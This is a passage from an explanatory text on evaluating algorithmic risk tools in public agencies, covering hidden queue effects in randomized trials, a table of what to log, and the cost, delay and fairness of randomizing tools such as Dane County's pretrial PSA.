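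A trial that randomizes cases can miss this harm. If the tool handles half of the cases, total referrals rise by 5 percent, which raises utilization to 0.945 and the average wait to about 17 days. Families in both groups wait in the same queue, so the trial finds no difference in their waiting times, even though everyone waits almost twice as long as before. To detect the harm, the agency has to compare whole offices or track waiting times starting before the launch.

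### What to log from the first day

Most of the uncertainties in the earlier cases come from records that nobody kept. *Discretion in the Loop* recommends recording both the tool's outputs and how staff interpreted and used them. These records would cover the main gaps:

| What to record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The tool's output, version and inputs in every case, including hidden ones | How the tool would have done alone, and whether its data were wrong |
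| Who saw the output, and when | Whether staff had already made up their minds |
| The action taken, including the original draft and the final text | What staff changed or left alone |
| The reason for each override | Whether staff had other information, other goals or no trust in the tool |
| Time spent, including on outputs that nobody used | Whether the tool saves work overall |
| Changes to the inputs, such as edited answers or repeat runs | Whether people have learned to influence the output |
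| Appeals, their results and a random sample of unappealed decisions | How many mistakes go unchallenged |
| Waiting times for everyone, with and without the tool | Whether the tool has moved delays elsewhere |

The log should start before the tool is introduced, to provide a baseline for comparison. It should also preserve what the worker could see at the time, as the Utah trial's records do, to make it easier to see why a worker disagreed with the tool.

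Logging overrides can itself change behavior, because a worker who must explain each one may override less often. The logging requirement is therefore part of what the agency is testing. The stated reasons may also become a formality, as "flight risk" could in Kentucky. The agency can interview workers or review sample cases to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### Cost, delay and fairness

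Randomization can be cheap, since Dane County needed only case numbers and a printer. Most of the expense of a trial comes from following people afterward and linking records. Small agencies that find a trial too expensive can share the cost by running one together, as four counties did in Utah. A joint trial also includes more decision-makers.

Delay is a more serious problem. Dane County's final results came more than six years after its trial began, and the county didn't wait for them. According to the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), it would start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020. The tool was due to go into routine use four years before anyone had the full evidence on crime and missed court dates. An agency can publish effects on decisions and workloads within months and keep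 a small comparison group while it waits for the rest. But if an effect takes years to fade, no study design can measure that sooner.

The fairness objection is that chance decides who gets a tool that might protect them. If the Colorado trial's result is right, some children were harmed because their teams couldn't see the score. But nobody knew this in advance, and the tool could have turned out to be harmful. If the county had given every team the score at once, it would have had no comparison group to show whether children were safer.

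This reply is strongest when a tool is unproven, or when an agency can't supply it to everyone at once and must choose who gets it first. It gets weaker as evidence builds up, so the agency should decide before the trial what result would make it stop early, and have someone with no stake in the tool check the data as the trial runs.
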